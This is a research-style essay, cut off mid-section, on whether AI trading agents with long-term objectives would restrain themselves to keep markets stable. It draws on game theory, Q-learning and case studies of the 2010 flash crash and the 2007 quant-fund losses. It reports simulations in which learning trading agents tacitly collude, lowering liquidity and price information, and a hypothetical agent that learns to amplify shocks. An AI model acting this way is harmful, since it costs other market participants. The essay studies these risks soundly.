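# Whether AI trading agents with long-term objectives would coordinate to avoid destabilising markets

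## Trading agents, equilibrium and the argument for long-term objectives

An AI trading agent is software that chooses its own trades in pursuit of an objective, using either learned rules or a language model's reasoning. Much of the worry about such agents is that they could destabilise markets. Prices sometimes fall much further than the news warrants, because traders sell when they see others selling or because the firms that usually buy withdraw, and software that trades quickly and in bulk could make these falls worse. The optimistic response is that agents with long-term objectives should avoid trades that damage the market, because a trader who wrecks a market cannot keep earning money in it. If all the agents learn or reason this way, they should hold back together. This argument draws on market economics, game theory and experiments with learning software.

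### One sale

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 200,000 shares that have been trading at about $100. It is unlikely to find someone who wants exactly that many at that moment, so it sells to a market maker, a firm that offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Say the quotes are $99.95 and $100.05. The market maker buys the first few thousand shares at $99.95 and then lowers both quotes, partly because it now holds more stock than it wants and partly because such a persistent seller may know something bad about the company. The fund keeps selling and the quotes keep falling. By the time the fund has sold all its shares, the midpoint between the quotes is $99. Over the next hour, other buyers notice the cheap stock and the price rises to $99.60.

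The fall of $1 is the price impact of the sale. Sixty cents were temporary, a discount buyers wanted for taking so much stock at short notice. The other forty cents were permanent, because traders revised their view of what the share is worth. Liquidity is the ease of trading a large amount without moving the price much. If the same sale had moved the price by only five cents, the market would have been far more liquid.

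How the episode ends depends on who else is trading. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, distinguishes value traders from flow-analysis traders. A value trader looks for gaps between the market price and the price justified by all available information. At $99 this trader buys, and the price recovers. A flow-analysis trader tries to profit from supply and demand, regardless of what the share is worth. If this trader guesses that the fund has another 100,000 shares to sell, the profitable move is to sell immediately, even though the share is already cheap, and the price falls further. Hall judges a system's stability by whether it absorbs or amplifies an outside shock.

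He also treats a market as a machine for processing information. Its prices let people pass financial risk to one another, and they guide decisions elsewhere in the economy. Damage to the market can therefore mean volatile prices, thin trading or prices that carry little information. These problems do not always occur together, since prices can be stable even when trading is thin and they carry little information.

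### Agents that learn and agents that reason in words

Algorithms have traded for decades, but most of them follow instructions that a person wrote. The Wharton economist Itay Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, locates the novelty in agents that find their own strategies by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions, collecting the resulting profit or loss, and shifting towards whatever paid. A common version, and the one he uses in his experiments, is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. A state is what the agent can observe, such as the last price, and an action is an order, such as a sale of 500 shares. Each entry is a running estimate of what that action is worth in that state, with later profits included. After every trade the agent revises one entry:

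Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + ρ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, and Q(s, a) is the table entry for that pair. r is the profit the agent just made, and s′ is its new state. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for any action a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest experience counts relative to the old estimate. The discount factor ρ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one period later.

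A long-term objective enters the update through ρ. Suppose, for illustration, that the old estimate is 50, the learning rate 0.1, the profit 20, and the best entry in the new state 60. With ρ at 0.9, the bracket is 20 + 54 = 74, and the new estimate is 45 + 7.4 = 52.4. With ρ at 0, the bracket is just 20, and the new estimate is 45 + 2 = 47. After the same trade and the same profit, the patient agent (ρ = 0.9) is more inclined to repeat the trade, and the myopic agent (ρ = 0) is less inclined.

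The agent also has to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not have the highest entry, since it would otherwise never learn whether they are better. Programmers usually reduce the rate of exploration as the estimates become reliable.

The formula has no term for other traders, who affect the agent only through the profit r and the next state s′. But if they are learning too, an action that made money last month may lose money this month, so Goldstein thinks it is not enough to study each algorithm alone. When there are too many states for a table, programmers can use a neural network instead. The network turns inputs into outputs through many layers of adjustable weights, and its behaviour is much harder to predict by examining those weights than a table's is by reading its entries.

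The experimenter gives a language-model trader a written description of the market, its holdings, recent prices and perhaps some news, along with an instruction about what to pursue. The model reasons in text and then places an order. It starts with a great deal of information from its training text about markets, crashes and how traders behave, rather than with an empty table. Its objective depends on both the instruction and its training, and it has no ρ that anyone can read off. Hall makes a related point about tuning models with human feedback, which helps when a reward function is hard to write down but leaves nobody knowing exactly what reward function has resulted.

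### How much trading is autonomous

AI does very little trading on its own, as far as anyone has documented. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for the wholesale markets, gives the most detailed account for 2026. Drawing on discussions with FMSB members, it found AI mostly in small modules of larger systems. In a typical case, an algorithm spreads a big order over the day in line with trading volume. AI forecasts price and volume, while conventional code decides how to split and time the order. AI also helps order routers choose among trading venues. Every order passes through controls that contain no AI before it reaches the market, such as limits on price, order size and total position. FMSB found no fully autonomous systems in wholesale markets, and its understanding was that generative AI was not trading directly.

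The review is limited evidence. FMSB's members are the firms whose controls the review describes as largely adequate. Its case studies, including one in which reinforcement learning optimises the execution of currency trades, are illustrations, and it does not claim that any firm runs the systems described.

Official sources support this. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 examined principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and hedge funds with systematic strategies. When these firms used neural networks, they mostly did so within rule-based systems with a person in the loop. They were experimenting with strategies that could run with minimal human involvement, but were held back because such models need far more good data than many markets supply and may behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those of their training. A year earlier, Hall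 cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM in which proprietary traders relied mainly on linear and logistic regression, although most thought reinforcement learning was promising.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 118 firms described 55% of their AI use cases as involving some autonomous decision-making and 2% as fully autonomous. These figures don't measure trading, because they cover insurers, lenders and payment firms as well as investment firms. A new edition is due in 2026, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes the work as under way. A global survey summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* doesn't measure trading either. It found that about 21% of financial firms had taken AI agents beyond the pilot stage, and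 the law firm thinks that most of these are probably financial-technology companies with specialised products.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee on 1 April that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. She added that the risk could grow rapidly. The Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). On 30 June, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Her source was the FMSB review, so her statement and the review count as one piece of evidence.

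Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents already trade million-dollar assets. This seems to conflict with FMSB's account, though FMSB covers only the wholesale markets. An Advisor Perspectives editorial notes that retail traders can build their own agents and may be bolder than large firms. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms, so for now almost everything known about how learning traders behave towards one another comes from simulations.

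### Equilibrium and repetition

Suppose two agents trade the same thinly traded share every week. Each can trade either gently, with small orders spread over days, or aggressively. The table gives made-up weekly profits in thousands of dollars, with agent A's profit first in each cell.

| | B trades gently | B trades aggressively |
|---|---|---|
| **A trades gently** | 10, 10 | 1, 14 |
| **A trades aggressively** | 14, 1 | 4, 4 |

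If B trades gently, A earns 14 by trading aggressively and 10 by trading gently. If B trades aggressively, A earns 4 by trading aggressively and 1 by trading gently. A therefore earns more by trading aggressively whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both trade aggressively and earn 4, although each would earn 10 if both traded gently. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual gentleness is not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by switching to aggression. The game is a prisoner's dilemma.

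Other situations have more than one equilibrium, such as when both agents have money in a fund that must sell assets at poor prices whenever an investor leaves.

| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **A leaves** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

Each agent does best to stay if it expects the other to stay, and to leave if it expects the other to leave, so both staying and both leaving are Nash equilibria. The payoffs alone do not determine which one will occur. That depends on what the agents expect of each other, and those expectations can rest on almost anything, including what happened last time.

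If the two agents with the thinly traded share meet every week, with no known last week, they are playing a repeated game, in which each can respond later to what the other does now. Suppose A trades gently for as long as B does, but trades aggressively forever after B's first aggressive week. If B trades aggressively, it gains 4 that week (14 instead of 10) and loses 6 in every later week (4 instead of 10). Whether this is worthwhile depends on B's discount factor, which is how heavily it weighs later weeks. If both agents are patient enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both to trade gently. In real markets, an agent usually sees the price but not whether a particular rival has traded gently. It may therefore have to follow a price-trigger strategy, trading gently until it infers from the price that someone has probably deviated, and then trading aggressively as punishment.

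Hall gives the prisoner's dilemma version of this in a note to his speech, and adds that players who all understand it will all cooperate. That conclusion doesn't follow. Repeating the game adds equilibria, but aggression every week remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are, because being gentle with a rival that will be aggressive whatever happens only lowers an agent's payoff from 4 to 1.

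The definition of Nash equilibrium also doesn't cover how players reach one, only whether a given set of strategies qualifies. Economists have equilibrium theories for rational people, but according to Goldstein, nobody has established an equivalent for large reinforcement-learning algorithms that interact, so he and his colleagues run experiments on them.

### Acting together and acting alike

Agents coordinate when their choices fit together because each responds to what the others do or are expected to do. Investors in a fund can coordinate by all leaving their money in because each expects the others to stay, or by all withdrawing it because each expects the others to withdraw, so coordination does not guarantee a good result.

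Correlated behaviour looks like coordination from outside, but the agents act alike because they share data, models or rules, without responding to one another. FMSB imagines two dealers who separately deploy reinforcement-learning agents to quote prices in the bonds of mid-sized companies. If the agents have a similar structure, the same news may make both withdraw their quotes at the same moment, causing a sharp price move. Hall expects correlated behaviour to become more common over the medium term, because once the industry agrees on the best way to build a trading model, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different one.

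One way to tell the two apart is to ask how the others would have responded if one agent had behaved differently. If one of the bond dealers' agents had kept quoting, the other would still have withdrawn when the news came, whereas if one investor in the fund had visibly decided to stay, the others might have stayed too. The distinction is less clear when agents respond to a price that other agents have moved, as when two funds have the same rule for selling after a 5% fall and the first fund's sale triggers the second's. This is better counted as correlated behaviour, since neither rule is based on what the other fund is expected to do.

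Tacit collusion is a form of coordination in which agents sustain profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication. In Goldstein's simulations, speculators receive information about an asset's value and, in some conditions, each learns to trade on it less aggressively than it would under competition, so that all of them earn more. He reports that market liquidity falls as a result and that prices carry less information. Regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion, because they assume people can hardly sustain it otherwise. Goldstein doubts that this assumption holds for algorithms. FMSB considers the risk no different in principle from that of two human traders colluding, but it has no experiments to support this claim. Goldstein's evidence is experimental, though the agents he tested are fairly simple.

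Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where people want them to compete. They classify failures that arise from agents being too similar separately. Under this scheme, whether two traders' restraint is a success or a failure depends on how it affects everyone else. An agent's order book may not show whether it is avoiding selling into a panic or avoiding competition.

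### The argument in five premises

The hopeful reply can now be set out in full.

1. Destabilising the market costs the agent future profit.
2. A long-term objective makes the agent count that cost.
3. If all the agents count it, restraint is an equilibrium.
4. Learning agents reach that equilibrium and not another.
5. Traders with other objectives do not undo it.

Therefore, AI trading agents with long-term objectives will coordinate to avoid destabilising markets.

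The argument for long-term objectives holds that an agent seeking profit over a longer period would avoid destabilising markets, even if it did not value stability for its own sake. Both of Breeden's statements make a different proposal, that researchers explore whether agents' objectives could take account of public policy aims. An agent built that way would avoid destabilising trades because its objective gave weight to stability directly, whether or not instability reduced its profits. The argument for long-term objectives is more ambitious because it relies on ordinary profit-seeking alone.

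The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that an agent loses something itself when it destabilises the market. The pension fund's sale lowered the value of everyone else's shares, but that loss did not appear in the fund's accounts. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on others and is missing from the actor's own reward. The Bank of England, in its discussion of forced selling, observes that individual institutions may not factor in the collective impact of their actions. Hall goes further and imagines a flow-analysis agent that profits most from turmoil and therefore learns to amplify shocks.

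The second premise requires a definition of "long-term". A discount factor close to 1, a bonus based on wealth after ten years and a written instruction to a language model may each produce different behaviour. The premise also requires that the agent can connect today's trade with the later loss. A Q-learner can learn this connection only if it appears in its experience.

Whether restraint is an equilibrium depends on the game. In the fund example, restraint is an equilibrium even if the agents meet only once. In the example of the thinly traded share, it is an equilibrium only if the game is repeated and the agents are patient enough and can detect a deviation. Both games also have a bad equilibrium, so the argument still needs the fourth premise, a claim about which equilibrium the agents will reach through learning, which a payoff table cannot establish.

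The fifth premise concerns the other participants in the market: human traders, funds that must sell to repay a loan, and agents whose owners judge them on quarterly results. Their presence matters more over time because, as Hall describes, capital moves towards the traders who perform best, and those who fall behind lose their funding and leave the market. If restraint lowers an agent's profits in the years before it pays off, the agent may run out of capital before then.

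## What makes trading destabilising and who bears the cost

The first premise claims that destabilising the market costs an agent future profit. Whether that is true depends on what counts as destabilising and who loses money when it happens. Trading is destabilising if it removes liquidity when other people need it or moves prices away from fundamental value, which is the justified price that Hall's value traders try to estimate.

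Nobody observes fundamental value directly, so evidence that a price has moved away from it usually comes afterwards. If a price falls steeply and recovers within the hour, and no news explains either movement, the fall probably went too far. By this standard the pension fund's sale was slightly destabilising, since part of the fall soon reversed. Nearly every large order has some such effect. Falls become a concern when they are many times bigger or set off further selling.

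### Hard cases

Suppose a fund discovers that a company has been faking its profits, and sells the stock until the price falls from $100 to $60. Other shareholders lose a lot of money, but the new price is closer to what the company is worth, so the selling was not destabilising. An agent that avoided every trade likely to cause a large fall would also avoid the trades that put information into prices.

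A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If a share trades at $100 and is worth $80, short selling moves the price in the right direction until it reaches $80. But suppose other investors bought the share with borrowed money. As the price falls, their lenders demand more cash (a margin call), and those who can't pay have to sell, which may take the price to $65. The short seller was right that the share was overpriced, but helped start a fall that went too far. Under the definition, only the sales below $80 were destabilising, even though the sales above $80 triggered the margin calls. The definition therefore doesn't clearly settle whether the short seller's trading was destabilising, and I doubt any definition would.

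Some short sellers want the margin calls to happen. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) describes the bear raid, in which a ring of traders picks a stock that others bought with borrowed money, sells it short and profits as lenders force those investors to sell. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded to bear raids with a rule against short selling in a falling market, which stopped honest short sellers as well as raiders.

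The last case is a market maker that has already bought far more than it wanted, sees the price still dropping and stops quoting to survive. This is destabilising, because liquidity disappears just when sellers need it, but it isn't wrongdoing. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) draws on a theory that explains why such withdrawals matter so much. Being present in a market all day is expensive, so market makers keep their holdings small, often too small to absorb a sudden excess of sell orders. Prices then have to fall a long way before anyone will buy, so a crash can happen without bad news or unreasonable behaviour.

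### Who pays

The first premise is about a cost to the agent itself, so it helps to sort destabilising episodes by who bears the loss.

| Episode | What happens | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Predatory race to sell | Large traders sell alongside one that must sell | The large traders in distress |
| Manipulation | A trader moves the price on purpose and profits from how others react | Outsiders |
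| Run | Investors leave early because those who stay will get less | Whoever leaves last |
| Unchosen feedback | Traders' rules react to the price and volume that other rules produce | Almost anyone trading at the time, including those whose rules caused it |

Real episodes can belong in more than one row. Some bubbles are also manipulation, because traders create them to sell to latecomers. The fund in which each investor stays only if the other does is also a small example of a run.

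### Selling alongside a trader who must sell

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model has two groups of traders. Strategic traders, such as hedge funds, are large enough to move the price and take this into account. Long-term investors, such as pension funds, look only at the current price and buy more as it falls. The price is

p = μ − λ(S − X)

Here μ is the asset's expected final value, S is the number of shares in existence and X is the number that strategic traders hold. The long-term investors hold the rest, S − X. The price falls by λ for every extra share these investors have to hold, so a high λ means an illiquid market. Each strategic trader can hold only a limited number of shares, and together they cannot hold them all. Without these limits, they would buy until the price reached μ. They also pay a penalty if they trade too fast.

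In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, there are 40 shares with an expected final value of 140 each. Two strategic traders hold 8 shares each and can hold at most 10. Long-term investors hold the other 24, and each share they hold lowers the price by 1 (λ = 1), so the price is 140 − 24 = 116. One strategic trader then gets into financial difficulty and must sell all its shares, and the other finds out.

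1. The distressed trader sells its 8 shares as fast as it can without paying the penalty.
2. The other trader, the predator, sells its own 8 shares at the same time and the same speed. The long-term investors have now taken 16 extra shares, and the price has dropped to 100.
3. The distressed trader has nothing left to sell. The predator buys 10 shares, and the price rises to 110.

The price would have ended at 110 even without predation, because one strategic trader holding its maximum of 10 leaves 30 shares for the long-term investors. Predation made it fall 10 below that level first. The predator keeps selling below 110, even though it knows the price will return there, because the victim is still pushing the price down. The predator sells its last share for 101 on average and buys it back for 100.50.

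The victim receives 864 for its shares. It would have received 896 if the predator had waited for it to finish selling and then bought two shares to reach its limit. Predation therefore costs the victim 32, which the predator gains. In either case, the long-term investors end up with six more shares and pay 678 for them, because they buy extra shares as the price falls and sell them back at the same prices as it rises. Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that predation doesn't harm long-term investors as a group. This conclusion depends on the assumption that these investors never try to profit from price swings, and it leaves out any harm from people elsewhere relying on the wrong price.

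The predator in this model maximises its wealth at the end of the game. It does not discount later profits, and it accepts a fall in the value of its own shares along the way, so making it more patient would not stop the predation.

Competition among predators reduces the damage. Each wants to buy back before the others do, so they all start buying before the victims have finished selling. When Brunnermeier and Pedersen keep the total number of shares fixed and put a third of the strategic traders in distress, their formula gives an overshoot of about 3.3 with three traders, 0.8 with nine and 0.3 with 27. The predators would earn more if they all delayed buying, but they can't sustain this in the model because they don't see one another's trades. If they could see and punish early buying, repeated predation might become collusive.

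Predation can also hurt the predator. In an extension of the model, any trader whose wealth falls below a threshold must sell everything, so one trader's distress can lower the price enough to push others below the threshold. Brunnermeier and Pedersen give an example with six traders in which a loss to one causes three more to fail. With the same losses and wealth, there is another equilibrium in which only the first trader fails, because everyone expects only the first to fail. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also mention, but do not analyse, equilibria in which a trader refrains from preying for fear of putting itself in distress, which is the sort of restraint the first premise requires.

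In the model, traders never keep enough spare capital to rule out predation, even though any of them might be the next victim. Spare capital would let them buy from a distressed seller, but it earns nothing in normal times, so a trader will hold it only if crises sometimes make it profitable.

The evidence that real traders behave this way is mostly anecdotal. *Business Week* reported that when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was failing in 1998, Goldman Sachs and other firms sold the assets they knew the fund had to sell. Goldman admitted selling but said it had acted honourably and had no confidential information.

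### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share indices were already down more than 4% on 6 May 2010, amid worries about Greece, when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the report, but the commissions themselves took no view of its conclusions.

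At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) named as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, bought many of the contracts at first and then began selling them. The price fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, according to passages quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 because they were mostly trading the same contracts among themselves.

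The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's explanation that the fund's algorithm tied its selling to trading volume, so it sold faster when high-frequency traders traded more with one another. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. An algorithm selling a fixed 9% of volume would therefore sell nearly eight times as fast, just when buyers were scarcest.

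By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price stabilised when trading resumed. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23. The fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many came from small investors, including some who had standing orders to sell if the price fell below a certain point. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, so the lasting losses fell on people who had sold at bad prices that were not extreme enough for their trades to be cancelled.

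Not everyone accepts the report's emphasis on one order. The exchange's operator called the fund's orders legitimate hedging and pointed out that they were a small part of the day's volume (about 1.5%, by Kirilenko and colleagues' count). J. R. Varma, in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, asks why high-frequency traders would have bought a net 200 more contracts if they were desperate to sell the ones they had. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

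Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts on both sides. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these traders did not cause the crash. As a group, they rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, about $200 million, on any of the four days, and they managed their holdings during the fall much as they had before. But they made it worse. On the three earlier days, they bought about 32 more contracts in seconds when the price rose by its smallest possible step than in seconds when it didn't move, while ordinary market makers sold about 14 more. High-frequency traders often took the last contracts available at the best price just before it moved, so slower traders had to accept a worse one. When the price is already falling fast, this speeds up the fall.

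The same records suggest that many others were selling alongside the fund. Accounts that finished the day as substantial net sellers often sold more than 5,000 contracts a minute in total during the fall, while the fund's algorithm averaged about 2,600. The report and this research are not independent evidence, because the report drew on an early version of the paper. The CFTC later closed academic access to the data, so outside researchers probably cannot check it.

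Some of the selling pressure may also have been fake. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao in April 2015 with fraud and manipulation, including spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give a false impression of supply or demand. He had allegedly done this in E-minis just before the crash. It is uncertain how much this contributed, but to the extent that it did, the crash resulted partly from manipulation and not only from unlucky feedback.

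### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Three years before the flash crash, a similar process took several days rather than about half an hour, and mostly hurt professionals. In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares with mathematical models suffered record losses. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold others short in equal amounts, so that a general rise or fall should have made little difference. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes heavy losses on 7 and 8 August, when the overall market moved relatively little, and further losses on the 9th. Press reports said that some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month. Prices recovered much of the ground on the 10th.

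Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund or trading desk had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related debt. Closing a market-neutral portfolio means selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it has sold short. Other funds had used similar methods to build similar portfolios, so they lost money on both the shares they owned and the ones they had sold short. To stay within their risk limits, they closed positions too, which moved prices further. Funds that had cut back by the 9th then missed part of the recovery.

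A follow-up paper with the same main title, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, uses records of individual trades to date the initial selling more precisely. It identifies one burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and another on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. The paper also simulates a simple form of market making, buying shares that had just fallen and selling shares that had just risen. This strategy lost money that week, which the paper takes as a sign that real market makers withdrew capital from 8 August, just when the funds needed someone to trade with. The strategy did better the longer it held its positions.

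This last result gives the optimistic argument some support, since a trader who could wait earned more for supplying liquidity. But the funds under pressure could not wait, and a longer-term objective would not have given them more cash or looser risk limits. The evidence is also indirect. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' own records and ask readers to be sceptical. They first thought that some of those involved knew what had happened, but later doubted that even those people had seen the whole picture. If so, the funds acted alike without coordinating, and each unintentionally added to the fall.

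### When the harm comes back to the trader

Liquidity is a shared resource. Every trader benefits when it is plentiful, but a seller who takes the highest bids leaves lower ones for the next seller. Because other traders bear most of that cost, each trader has a reason to use too much liquidity.

Suppose an aggressive sale earns an agent $2 million but makes the market worse for everyone over the following year, at a total cost of $50 million. If the agent does 2% of the trading and bears 2% of the cost, it loses $1 million and is still $1 million ahead. Even with a discount factor of 1, which would count the agent's later loss in full, its reward would not include the $49 million lost by others. Restraint would be more profitable only if the agent bore more than 4% of the cost. The first premise therefore needs to be strengthened to require that destabilising the market costs the agent more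 than the agent gains.

Having more traders can make a market either more or less stable. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, prices overshoot less when there are more predators. But if many small agents share a market, each bears less of any damage it does, so it has less self-interested reason to hold back.

The premise is most plausible when falling prices hurt the trader's own order. The mutual fund in 2010 was selling into a decline that its own algorithm was feeding, so an agent that cared about the final proceeds would have had good reason to slow down. The premise is less plausible for August 2007. The quantitative funds as a group would have lost less if they had all held on, but a single fund near its limits could not count on the others to do so, and selling early might have saved it. The same is true of a run, where the loss falls on those who stay too long, so an agent that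 expects to be among the first out expects to bear little of it.

A predatory trader has a reason to hold back if the falling price could force it to sell too, but one with ample reserves can take the victim's money and carry on trading. The premise fails most clearly for manipulation, where the profit comes from outsiders' losses. A patient manipulator would hold back only if its victims might leave the market, reducing its future profits. That is possible, but Kirilenko and colleagues think flash crashes shake some participants' confidence only temporarily and probably do little to impair the market's basic functions. If the victims keep coming back, even a manipulator with long-term objectives has no future loss to consider.

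## What a long-term objective is and how it changes one trader

When a destabilising trade costs an agent more than it earns, the profit usually comes before the loss. The argument's second premise is that a long-term objective makes the agent take the later loss into account. Whether it does depends on what "long-term" means, and people use the word in at least five different ways.

### Five things called long-term

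| What people call long-term | What it means | An agent that has it but is short-term in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | The weight the agent gives to later rewards | A market maker that values profits years away but sells each share seconds after buying it |
| Scoring period | The time over which someone adds up the agent's results | A fund whose bonus depends on ten-year wealth, but which follows a fixed rule and never looks ahead |
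| Holding period | How long the agent keeps what it buys | An index fund that keeps shares for decades because its rules require it, without valuing later profits at all |
| Depth of planning | How many steps ahead the agent works out the consequences of a trade | An algorithm that plans every order for the next hour and ignores everything after that |
| Wish to stay in business | How much the agent will give up to avoid ruin | A trader who sells everything after one bad morning, to be sure of surviving the day |

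In human firms, some of these go together. *Investors' Horizons and the Amplification of Market Shocks* (Cella, Ellul and Giannetti, 2013) found slower portfolio turnover at US institutional investors that tied more of their managers' pay to long-term results, replaced managers less often or still had a founder in management. With software, a developer can set each one separately.

A Q-learning agent, for instance, can have a high discount factor without planning ahead. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates Q-learning agents with a baseline discount factor (ρ) of 0.95. The agents have no model of the market to predict where a trade will lead. Each agent's state consists of the last period's price, the last period's asset value and the current asset value. If a trade does damage that doesn't change these three numbers, the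 agent's next state is the same as if the trade had done no damage, and so is the table entry it uses to judge the trade. Raising ρ would not make the agent take that damage into account.

Patience also differs from caution about ruin. Suppose an agent earns 1 per decision and can make a trade that earns an extra 3 immediately but has a 10% chance of putting it out of business afterwards. With ρ at 0.95, its later profits are worth 19 today, so the expected loss is 1.9 and it makes the trade. With ρ at 0.99, they are worth 99, so the expected loss is 9.9 and it declines, as the optimists would want. But suppose the agent is instead offered a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling all its future profits and a 40% chance of ending them. The gamble raises its expected profits by a fifth whatever the value of ρ, so an agent that maximises expected profit accepts a 40% risk of ruin however patient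 it is. To make it refuse, a developer would have to change something else in the objective, such as by adding a penalty for ruin.

### The effective horizon

An agent with discount factor ρ values a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on as

r₀ + ρ · r₁ + ρ² · r₂ + ρ³ · r₃ + …

If every reward is 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − ρ), which is the agent's effective horizon. With ρ at 0.95, the horizon is 20, so an endless stream of equal rewards counts as much as 20 of them without discounting. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but with less and less weight. A reward 20 decisions away has a weight of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and one 100 decisions away has a weight of about 0.006.

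The horizon is a number of decisions, so its length in time depends on how often the agent decides. With ρ at 0.95, an agent that decides once a second has a horizon of 20 seconds, and one that decides once a day has a horizon of 20 trading days, or about a month. In the flash crash of 2010, the E-mini fell and recovered in 36 minutes. The agent that decides every second gives a reward one minute away a weight of about 0.05 and one 36 minutes away practically none, so it could ignore almost everything that happened in the crash despite having the same discount factor as the daily trader.

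An agent that decides once a day needs a discount factor ρ of about 0.996 to have a one-year horizon. An agent that decides every second needs a ρ of about 0.9999998, because it makes about 5.9 million decisions a year (about 252 US trading days of 23,400 seconds each). A period in the model used by Dou and colleagues has no fixed length in clock time, so we can't convert the ρ of 0.95 in their simulations into a horizon in days or months.

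Setting ρ so close to 1 makes learning very slow. The simplest Q-learner has one state, one action and a constant reward. Each update removes a fraction α(1 − ρ) of the error in its only table entry, where α is the learning rate, so removing about 63% of the error takes 1/α horizons. Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01, which makes 100 horizons. That is 2,000 updates, or about 33 minutes, for an agent with ρ at 0.95 that makes one decision a second. For an agent with a one-year horizon, it is 100 years of trading.

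Developers can avoid the wait by starting the table from good estimates or training the agent in a simulator that runs faster than the market. But an agent trained in a simulator learns about delayed losses there, and the simulator may not represent them well. Developers could also let the agent decide less often, but it would then react more slowly.

The owner could instead score the agent on its wealth at the end of the year, with no discounting within it. In January this agent cares about all the damage it might suffer before the year ends. On the last trading day it has no reason to care about the market's condition the next morning, unless its owner scores it again the following year and it values that score too.

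### Selling or waiting

Suppose an agent owns a share worth $100 whose price has dropped to $80 in a panic, and it expects the price to recover in 30 trading days. It decides once a day, and its reward is the money it receives when it sells. With ρ at 0.95, $100 in 30 days counts as $21 today, so the agent sells at $80 and adds to the panic. With ρ at 0.996, it counts as $89, so the agent holds, as it would with any ρ above about 0.993. In this example, which is the best case for the second premise, the patient agent doesn't need to agree anything with other traders or expect them to hold too.

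It depends on the agent not knowing that the price will fall further. An agent that is confident it can buy back at $70 tomorrow will sell today no matter how patient it is, as the predator does in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

Short-horizon traders have to care about the next price even if they know what the share is worth. Cella and colleagues quote Keynes, who wrote that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment worth 30 if you expect the market to price it at 20 in three months. A trader who must sell within three months is betting on what other traders will do.

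*Liquidity Black Holes* (Morris and Shin, 2004) models a market in which short-horizon traders have loss limits, prices at which they must close their positions. Each trader knows only its own limit. Long-horizon traders buy what the short-horizon traders sell, but they dislike risk, so they buy more only at lower prices.

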